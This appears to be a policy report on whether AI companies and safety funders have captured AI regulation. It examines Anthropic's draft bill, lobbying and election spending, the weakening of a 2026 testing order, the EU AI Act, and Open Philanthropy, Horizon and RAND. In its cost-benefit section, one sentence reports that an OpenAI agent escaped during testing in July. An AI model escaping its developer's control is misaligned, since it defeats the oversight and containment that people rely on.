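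Safety advocates compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's bill much weaker. Under it, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the bill did not require it to consider the harm of not blocking the model. He thought the bill would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are now.

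Hashim did like some of the draft, and thought its provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's. A spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies". After several days of criticism, Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

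The features that upset safety advocates would also have made the bill a poor way to keep rivals out. The airline board could protect established airlines because it had wide discretion to refuse new ones. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not refuse anyone permission to train a model, set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as safe. If Bullock is right that audits would become cheap, small developers could afford them too. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. If so, Anthropic was seeking weak duties and protection against the government, which is closer to corrosive capture than to a barrier to entry. No member of Congress had adopted the text, so it is evidence of what Anthropic wanted, not of capture itself.

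Amodei took a different line in public that autumn. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for laws requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a later passage in which Amodei says federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wrote that companies that obey the new rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. That answers Erickson's complaint in September that Amodei had left out liability, the cost that would grow with Anthropic's success.

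Cimino said the gap existed because some of the pacing ideas were too new to put into a bill. That may be why the draft contained no speed limit, but it doesn't explain the limits on state law, which Congress had been arguing about since 2025. Anthropic may have been offering what it thought Congress would pass, or it may have changed its position because the leak embarrassed it. By then Trahan had released a new version of the FRONTIER Act that was also a federal floor, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Amodei's proposals still met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

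### Telling sincere support from strategic support

A company might endorse a safety bill because it wants safety or because it wants protection from rivals, and the endorsement alone doesn't show which. Companies with these different motives would probably disagree about how to pay for the bill. Suppose Congress replaced the fixed $2 million cost with a levy of 0.4 per cent of revenue and used the money to test every developer's models. The firm with $10 million in revenue would pay $40,000 instead of $2 million, and a firm with $20 billion would pay $80 million. The public would get the same tests, but the largest companies would lose their advantage. If a developer supported the fixed cost but opposed the levy, critics would have much better evidence that it wanted protection than they could get from any of its statements about extinction.

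The steps a company takes when its competitors don't have to follow are also evidence of its motives. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. Voluntary steps are more convincing the longer a company keeps them up without a law that binds its rivals, because it can drop them when they become burdensome.

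A person's past views are weak evidence of their motives. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so he is unlikely to have invented his concern to protect its sales. But that doesn't explain why the company's lawyers wrote a particular clause ten years later. Internal messages about how the clause would affect competitors would be better evidence.

Companies' requests to change California's SB 53 could help test Sacks's accusation without relying on leaks. The state's technology department must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider the views of industry and open-source developers. If Anthropic or OpenAI asked it to lower the $500 million revenue threshold without showing that smaller developers posed a serious danger, the accusation would become much more plausible. A request to cover heavily funded laboratories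 with no revenue would be harder to interpret, because it would close a real gap in the law but also burden the companies' most threatening new rivals.

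## Does company influence mostly make AI rules weaker?

Companies can profit from avoiding binding rules, and many critics think large AI companies influence policy mainly by keeping rules absent, voluntary or weak. The AI Now Institute contrasts two events from 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to let a federal institute test their models, which AI Now takes as a sign that officials had accepted industry's lead. But much of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that proposed binding duties.

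The companies don't always get what they want. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025). Several large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. In December President Trump signed an order threatening states with lawsuits and funding cuts over their AI laws, which gave the ban's supporters part of what Congress had refused them.

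### A hundred news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps how companies influence AI regulation. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the researchers also drew on studies of tobacco, oil and drug companies. They identified 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings; conflicting roles, such as the revolving door; market influence; evasion of the law; and influence over research and public debate.

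The researchers tested the list on 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a set of 100 that the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits, held in Britain in 2023, South Korea in 2024 and France in 2025. The first period also covered the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. A search returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only the Reuters articles, filtered the titles by keyword to get 683, picked 181 of those by hand and sampled 75.

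Two people coded each article separately and copied out the passages that supported their labels. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. For example, one coder had counted a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government. The group decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label.

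The final count was 249 instances in 89 articles. Influence over research and debate was the most common group, followed by evasion of the law. Coders found a company disregarding existing law in 17 articles and misinterpreting it in 14, mostly law on antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour. In 49 articles, they also found arguments they thought served to justify capture. The most frequent were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing an AI race, came third.

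Coders found lobbying in ten of the 25 articles from the experts' own collection but in only two of the 75 from Reuters. People who study capture probably save articles about lobbying, while ordinary news reports on a summit rarely mention it because most lobbying happens in private, so neither figure measures how common lobbying is.

Birhane and colleagues also state that they didn't measure the extent of capture or whether any mechanism changed a regulation, so the 89 per cent figure doesn't show that companies had captured that share of AI policy. Some of their labels cover conduct that would fail the two-part test for capture. A company that breaks a copyright law may do harm without influencing any lawmaker. An official who warns that a rule will hurt competitiveness can receive the label "government adopting industry framing", even if they reached that view independently.

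The largest gap in the evidence on whether influence mostly weakens rules is that the labels don't record what a company wanted. Lobbying for a licence that shuts out start-ups and lobbying against any licence both count as lobbying. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 feared weak rules more than barriers to entry, but that was their judgement rather than a count of cases. A better study would follow a set of bills from first draft to final text, record every change each company asked for, and count how many requests of each kind succeeded.

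### When a safety test becomes a reason to wait

Companies can also resist regulation by doing safety work. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow a distinction that the law professor Tim Wu made in 2003 about file-sharing software. Some technology helps a company avoid an existing law, for example by moving data into a form the law doesn't cover. Other technology helps the company change future laws, and Yew and Judge put much of AI safety research in the second category.

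One of their examples concerns evaluations, the tests developers use to check whether a model has dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework committing them to stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. These commitments depend on the tests detecting that level, and Anthropic describes its evaluations in its framework as providing "strong evidence". But in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, Dario Amodei wrote that the science being young was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023 and suggested that officials help the science mature.

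The evaluations were good enough to support a company's own promises but too new to support a law. Governments and companies then funded more research on them, and the growing field made voluntary frameworks look more scientific. According to Yew and Judge, this draws officials towards voluntary standards without anyone having to oppose regulation openly.

They don't claim that the tests are useless, and both of the companies' statements could be true. A rough test may justify caution with a model and still be a bad thing to write into a statute that takes years to amend. But a company should then be equally modest about reassuring results. If it calls evaluations too immature for legislation while citing a passed evaluation as proof that its product is safe, officials have good reason to be suspicious.

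Later events support only part of the argument. California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. The voluntary practice therefore shaped a law, as Yew and Judge would expect, but didn't prevent one. Amodei stopped saying it was too early and in 2026 called for mandatory testing, though Anthropic's leaked draft bill asked for less.

### What became of Europe's rules

The European Union's AI Act has a longer record than any American law on general-purpose models. The European Commission's first draft in 2021 mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. In 2022, as legislators considered covering general-purpose models, OpenAI told the Commission that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving such models to codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany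 had campaigned against strict duties.

Companies won their argument that the EU AI Act shouldn't automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk, but mostly lost their argument against binding duties for developers. In late 2023, critics feared that industry influence would leave developers with only a code of conduct. Instead, the final Act requires developers to document their models and have a copyright policy, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

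Google's request about open-source software was more successful. In its response to the 2021 draft, Google asked the EU to make clear that such software was out of scope, citing its importance to innovation. The final Act contains an exemption, which Yew and Judge cite as a case where technical framing succeeded. But the exemption doesn't cover prohibited or high-risk uses, or systems subject to transparency requirements. Open-source developers and researchers with much less money than Google also wanted an exemption, so it's hard to say how much Google's request mattered.

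Companies can also weaken a law after legislators have passed it. They helped draft the code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties. According to an analysis cited by Birhane and colleagues, each version was weaker than the last until the protections for human rights became optional. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules, some of them until August 2028. Birhane and colleagues think the Commission adopted industry's call for simpler rules uncritically. The Commission also had a practical reason for delay, since the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

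### Who outspends whom

American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported about $1.8 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic's reported spending rose from about $0.7 million to just over $3 million over the same period. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, more than four times as much as the other two combined. Companies don't have to break these totals down by subject, and Meta also lobbies on privacy, child safety and tax, so only part of its total went to lobbying on AI.

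Much more money goes into elections. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants a single, light national framework in place of state AI laws. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025, and its main donors were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Meta had put about $65 million into its own super PACs by early 2026, mainly for state elections.

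On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards and hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million. Leading the Future and Meta together had about two and a half times the top of that range. Both sides kept raising money for the November midterms, so the final totals are higher than these early figures.

Most of this money supports lighter rules, but the largest known donation to the side that wants stronger ones came from a frontier developer. OpenAI's president was funding a campaign for light regulation while the company publicly urged Congress to pass safety rules.

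Spending measures effort, but nobody has shown how many votes the money changed. Some of its effect may be impossible to observe. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. If a legislator elsewhere noticed this and decided not to introduce a similar bill, there would be no record of that decision.

### From a mandatory test to a voluntary one

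An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 is a good test of whether company influence weakens AI rules, because several people have described how earlier drafts differed. The administration had begun to worry about Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find serious security flaws in software without help. According to *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), press reports of a plan to test powerful models before release first appeared on 4 May.

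Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal sent a letter, made public on 6 October, to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that they wanted answers about industry influence on testing rules the government still hadn't released. 李 gave a detailed account of the letter on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*.

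According to the senators, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote a draft in May that required a 60-day government evaluation, then 75 days in which only a limited group could use the model. The government could have blocked any model whose risk it found unacceptable. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and that officials then made the scheme voluntary and narrower. Later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk reportedly took their own concerns to Trump, and the testing window shrank from 90 days to 30.

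Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but postponed it. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call it off, and that they had found sympathetic listeners on the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) also gave Sacks and Zuckerberg a key role. According to Semafor, OpenAI supported the order, so the companies were not acting together.

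*White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* cites three people who said industry officials had asked for the window to shrink from 90 days to 14. The final window was 30 days, which gave them 60 of the 76 days they wanted cut.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It set up a voluntary process for developers to share their most capable models with the government before wider release, and a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. The next day Senator Mark Warner told Bessent at a hearing that the order was a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. According to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), Bessent denied this and said the only change from a previous draft was cutting the deadline for creating the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30. Warner replied that his draft had been "stronger than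 strictly voluntary".

Sacks gave a different account from Bessent's. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes him calling the change from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying new models. He was clearly talking about the review of models, not the deadline for a clearinghouse. Bessent may have been comparing the order with a different draft, or he may have been wrong. Sacks's account is useful evidence because he welcomed the change and had no reason to invent a concession to industry.

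| Step | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A May draft made testing mandatory | The senators' letter; Warner's memory of a stronger draft | Reported |
| Google, Anthropic and OpenAI executives objected to it | Press reports that the senators cite | Reported |
| Trump postponed the signing on 21 May | His own remarks | Documented |
| Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks urged him to stop | Anonymous sources | Reported |
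| The review window fell from 90 days to 30 | Sacks's public statement, at odds with Bessent's testimony | Documented in part |
| The signed order is voluntary | Its published text | Documented |
| Company objections caused the changes | Timing, and anonymous accounts of the delay | Mostly inferred |
| The public is worse off as a result | A judgement about which rule is better | Inferred |

### Did the companies cause the change?

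The evidence of company influence is much stronger here than for the 2023 Insight Forums. Named people made a known request, and a change in the direction they wanted followed within 12 days, which is strong evidence that they influenced the 30-day window. The evidence is much weaker for the more important change from mandatory to voluntary testing. PBS reported that officials had already presented the 21 May version as voluntary, so Musk and Zuckerberg's intervention that week probably didn't cause that change. The senators attribute it to earlier objections by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but no public draft or message proves this.

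Anthropic's alleged role is particularly hard to interpret. Its executives supposedly objected to a draft that let the government block models, but a few weeks later, in June, Amodei publicly called for the government to have the power to stop dangerous ones. Anthropic may have wanted the government to have less power than it called for in public, or it may have objected to a narrower part of the draft, such as the 135 days of review or the agency in charge.

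Officials had their own reasons to weaken the plan. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes him saying the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting that lead partly to the refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Trump had held that view since returning to office, long before anyone drafted this order.

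The delay may also have had ordinary causes. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over authority in which Bessent thought a White House cyber official was moving too slowly. Four people told reporters that several chief executives couldn't attend the signing at short notice.

None of this rules out company influence. According to Birhane and colleagues, Musk had given $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. A president who already dislikes regulation is also easy to persuade. Semafor's sources said the lobbying worked because it appealed to officials who already wanted faster AI development. If so, the outcome required both the lobbying and the officials' existing beliefs, and neither can be singled out as the real cause.

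Warren and Blumenthal asked for evidence that could settle the matter. According to 李, they wanted the successive drafts, records of meetings with companies, and the answers to a 31-item questionnaire that the cyber office had reportedly sent to industry. They also asked whether officials had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups and academics. They set a deadline of 19 October, but the administration does not seem to have replied publicly.

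### Self-policing, and what it does to newcomers

The pattern continued in the autumn. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, wrote that officials were considering two kinds of AI regulator in early September, both run by industry, and that Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump about the plan. Duprey (2026), in *Gang of 3*, reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia each called the White House, and that a proposed federal oversight body then disappeared. Duprey writes for an investment site, and the calls were private, so this account needs better confirmation before anyone relies on it.

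On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the accord included internal and external reviews of the technology. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Warren and Blumenthal, again citing press reports, wrote that Zuckerberg had been central to producing the accord and that Huang had helped recruit other companies.

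The companies' role in this policy is public because they signed it. It is unclear whether they displaced anything stronger. Trump had said earlier the same day that he would never stifle the technology, so the likely alternative was no agreement. An accord that leads to even a few useful outside reviews would be better than that, but its critics fear that Congress will now see less need for a law.

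Weak rules can also protect established companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, published a coalition letter objecting to the secrecy of the testing framework under Executive Order 14409. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and "enable regulatory capture". A start-up that doesn't know what the government tests for can't prepare for the tests, while a company in regular contact with officials can. A voluntary scheme could therefore fail to restrain the leading companies and still make it harder to compete with them.

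### When a lighter rule may be the better one

Proving capture would require showing both that companies got testing made voluntary and that mandatory testing would have served the public better. Blumenthal did not choose that second standard after the fact, since Roll Call (2026) reports that he and the Republican Josh Hawley already had a bill to make the reporting and monitoring of advanced AI mandatory, which Hawley had introduced the previous September. But the Senate had not passed it, and a senator's own bill is a contested benchmark for the public interest.

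The reported May draft would have had drawbacks. Its two stages total 135 days, or about four and a half months. If Erick Erickson is right that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a rival that avoided the review could catch up before an American company had finished it. A long review would also delay useful products, including tools for finding and fixing security flaws.

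Suppose the full review costs the public $1 billion in delayed benefits for each model, and a dangerous release would cause $200 billion of harm. If the review makes that harm one percentage point less likely, it prevents an expected $2 billion of damage and is worth its cost. If it lowers the chance by only a quarter of a point, it prevents an expected $500 million, which is less than it costs. A review before public release would also miss dangers that arise while a company is still testing a model, as when the OpenAI agent escaped in July.

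Smaller companies also objected to mandatory review. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, called approval modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's process "unworkable" and especially harmful to start-ups. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that ACT got more than half its funding from Apple, so it doesn't represent small firms fully independently. Even so, it raised the same concern about compliance costs as critics who accuse OpenAI or Anthropic of seeking barriers to entry.

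A power to block models can also be abused. Two weeks after the order, Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), by late June executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised restrictions worse than anything President Biden had proposed. In August, five Democratic senators complained about the administration's "opaque" standards for judging models. If companies fully controlled the government, it would hardly have treated them this way. Weak formal rules had left officials free to act case by case, which neither the companies nor their critics wanted.

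*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the argument that competition with China justifies weaker AI rules. It argues that countries that drop safeguards to win a race create a danger they all share, and that national security calls for stronger rules. This is a good reply to anyone who treats speed as the only aim, but it doesn't show that any particular safeguard is worth the delay it causes. It's least convincing for a rule that binds only one side.

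Weak rules can be worse than none, depending on whom they cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, such as a firm making a medical tool. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can reduce safety. For example, the developer might do less safety work because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together, because each can rely on the other to do its part. On this model, a developer that lobbied to put all the duties on its customers could leave the public less safe than with no rule, and might also lose some of the gains it would have made under a stricter rule.

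## Can independent AI safety advocates themselves capture policy?

Officials also take advice from people who don't build AI models and wouldn't be bound by AI rules, and critics call some of that capture too. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists to work inside the American government. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a foundation that mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics say a network of donors, think tanks and experts placed in government has steered policy towards its shared view of how dangerous AI is.

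### Does the definition cover a foundation?

Under the definition at the start of this report, the special interest behind regulatory capture is usually the regulated industry, but it could also be a foundation. Wei and colleagues and Carpenter and Moss use narrower tests that count only influence by industry. By those tests, advocates can take part in capture only if their work ends up serving a company.

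Some critics speak of "ideological capture", which would mean that people who share a belief have swayed policy against the public interest, whether or not they make money from it. The term describes who influences policy and why, whereas cultural capture describes how an official absorbs an outlook. Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about regulation that "over-emphasizes certain policy goals over others", a harm that fits ideological capture well.

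Opponents of almost any successful movement could accuse it of ideological capture. Campaigners against smoking funded research, trained experts and found allies in government, and tobacco companies could have called that capture. To be useful, the term has to require more than success in changing policy. It could reasonably also require that the network hid its ties from officials or kept people who disagreed from being heard. An official who knows who is paying the advocates, has listened to the other side and still agrees with the advocates has been persuaded rather than captured.

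Hidden ties matter because officials can't discount advice for a bias they don't know about. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a senator who knows an expert's bias can allow for it. But a senator may treat a fellow who works in the office as ordinary staff and follow the advice as given, which has the same effect as letting the fellow decide. The average loss is then the square of the bias. If the fellow wants rules stricter than the public's ideal by 0.1, the loss is 0.01, much less than the 0.083 the senator would lose with no advice. If the gap is 0.3, the loss is 0.09, and the senator would have done slightly better with no adviser.

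### The fellows in Congress

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the Politico report, which found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows in Washington. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three of the four senators who ran the AI Insight Forums, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets non-profit organisations pay such salaries.

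The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the organisation at the centre of the story, trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year posts. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, and Moskovitz and Tuna's other foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI one of the world's gravest dangers. The programme has continued, with a listing at Rutgers inviting applications until the end of August 2026 for posts starting in 2027.

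Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and lets the host office decide what a fellow works on. It has placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about effective altruism and about limits on chip exports, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon also says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs.

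Published dissent is good evidence that Horizon doesn't demand loyalty, but the essays don't show how common dissenters are. A funder can also shape advice without giving orders, as drug companies could by supporting researchers whose methods already suited them. People who fear advanced AI may be more likely to apply for a fellowship in AI policy.

Horizon's disclosure has limits too. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* list about $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave 39 per cent of it. Another 59 per cent came through four donor-advised funds, which hold money for individual givers and pass it on, usually without naming them in public filings. The records therefore don't show how many people paid for the fellowships, or whether Moskovitz and Tuna gave more than Good Ventures' 39 per cent.

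It is harder to find what the fellows changed. If they had steered the three senators towards extreme risk, the roadmap those senators published with Chuck Schumer in May 2024 should have reflected it. That document was firm about research spending and vague about testing models. Blumenthal's plan to license high-risk AI was closer to what many safety advocates wanted, but it was also close to what OpenAI's chief executive had asked for in May 2023, so it looks awkward that a fellow came from OpenAI. However, Josh Hawley, who doesn't appear on Lazzaro's list of senators with fellows, backed the same plan. Nobody has published a draft or email showing that the fellow wrote any of it.

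The evidence on chips is slightly better. In its profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Horizon credits her with work "supporting export controls". After hosting a fellow, Republican senator Jim Banks introduced a bill in 2025 to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. Many national security specialists with no connection to effective altruism want the same controls, so we can't tell from the policy alone who caused it.

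Defenders also say that industry has far more to spend. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures, while Horizon took in roughly $10 million a year. OpenAI's president and his wife gave a single super PAC $50 million, The Information reports, more than Horizon's recorded income for three years. The comparison is fair for Horizon but less so for the whole network. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to one think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Think tank grants also differ from lobbying because a fellow may already be in the meeting that a lobbyist has to request.

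### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The best-documented accusation concerns RAND, a large think tank that does much of its work for the federal government. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for that section.

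In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, asked RAND to explain its role in Biden's executive order on AI. Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. Shortly before the signing, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told staff that their work had informed the order. A RAND spokesman later said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and that its purpose is to produce and share research (part of this reply appears in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023)).

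Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023. It gave $5.5 million in April, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, and $10.5 million in October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Both grants were for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and he put them into a training programme, a research fund, a centre for China studies and RAND's graduate school. Four later grants, including one for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and another in May 2025, bring the total to $32 million.

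This is stronger evidence of influence than anything from the Insight Forums, because insiders acknowledge that RAND supplied text, but it is much weaker evidence of harm. Officials who had already decided to write an order asked specialists for help, and the specialists proposed that the biggest developers report what they were doing, a duty that fell on OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether this looks like capture or ordinary think tank work depends on whether one thinks the duty was a burden with no benefit or that a government should know about such models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

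Cruz's letter is more useful for the documents it points to than for its conclusions. It calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", though most of Open Philanthropy's giving was funded by Facebook shares. The letter also treats AI safety as a continuation of what Cruz considers government censorship of social media.

Matheny had also worked in the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022, after founding CSET. He brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the same 1970 law, and Buchanan later helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. No donor was therefore covering the cost of the secondment. Buchanan said that he had followed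 every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Anthropic did later ask the Trump administration to keep chip controls, but that request is weak evidence of why officials had adopted them years earlier.

### The letter about research awards

Complaints about this network have come from Democrats as well as from Republicans and industry. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up a new AI Safety Institute and planned to pay outside groups for research. They objected that NIST had not announced a competition for the money or explained how it would choose recipients. They also wrote that AI safety research often cited itself and had received too little criticism from outside experts. The letter did not name any group that would receive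 money, but press reports connected the planned awards with RAND.

This worry is more practical than the general one about ideological capture. If researchers in a small field review each other's papers, and an agency then picks grantees from that field without a competition, people with other views have no chance to object. Public money would also have reinforced the donors' choices.

The House Science Committee's later behaviour suggests that its members could judge the field for themselves. Lazzaro lists the committee among the places where Open Philanthropy's fellows had worked, but it still sent the letter. Two months later, three of its signatories, Zoe Lofgren, Jay Obernolte and Haley Stevens, joined a request for another $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024)).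 They evidently wanted the research done but disliked how NIST was going about it.

### How close are the funders to Anthropic?

If safety funders were acting for a company, the narrow definition of capture would apply. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, and the organisations' own pages show an overlap in October 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, recommended the $10.5 million gift that Matheny would control. Muehlhauser was also on Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in September 2023, lists Matheny as one of the first five members of the trust that chooses part of that board. In October, RAND was also advising the White House on an order that would bind Anthropic.

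Nothing suggests that anyone broke a rule, and Anthropic designed the trust so that its members had no financial interest in the company. It was still a conflict of interest, because professional duties to a company can bias a person's judgement even without shares. The people involved seem to have agreed. Matheny left the trust that December to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Muehlhauser left the board in May 2024 because of his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*.

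| Person | Tie to Anthropic | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, main donor | Major investor in the first funding round, 2021 | Moved his stake, reportedly about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy | Board member | Left in May 2024 |
| Jason Matheny, RAND | Trustee | Left in December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano, safety researcher | Trustee | Left in April 2024 to head AI safety at the government's AI Safety Institute |
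| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy | Married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | Works at Anthropic and led its revised safety policy |

Four of the trust's first five members had left by the time the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined it. Anthropic announced that the last two to leave had finished their terms. Most of the formal ties have therefore ended, but financial ties remain in a different form. Although Moskovitz no longer stands to profit personally from Anthropic, his charity does, and any gains would let it make larger grants.

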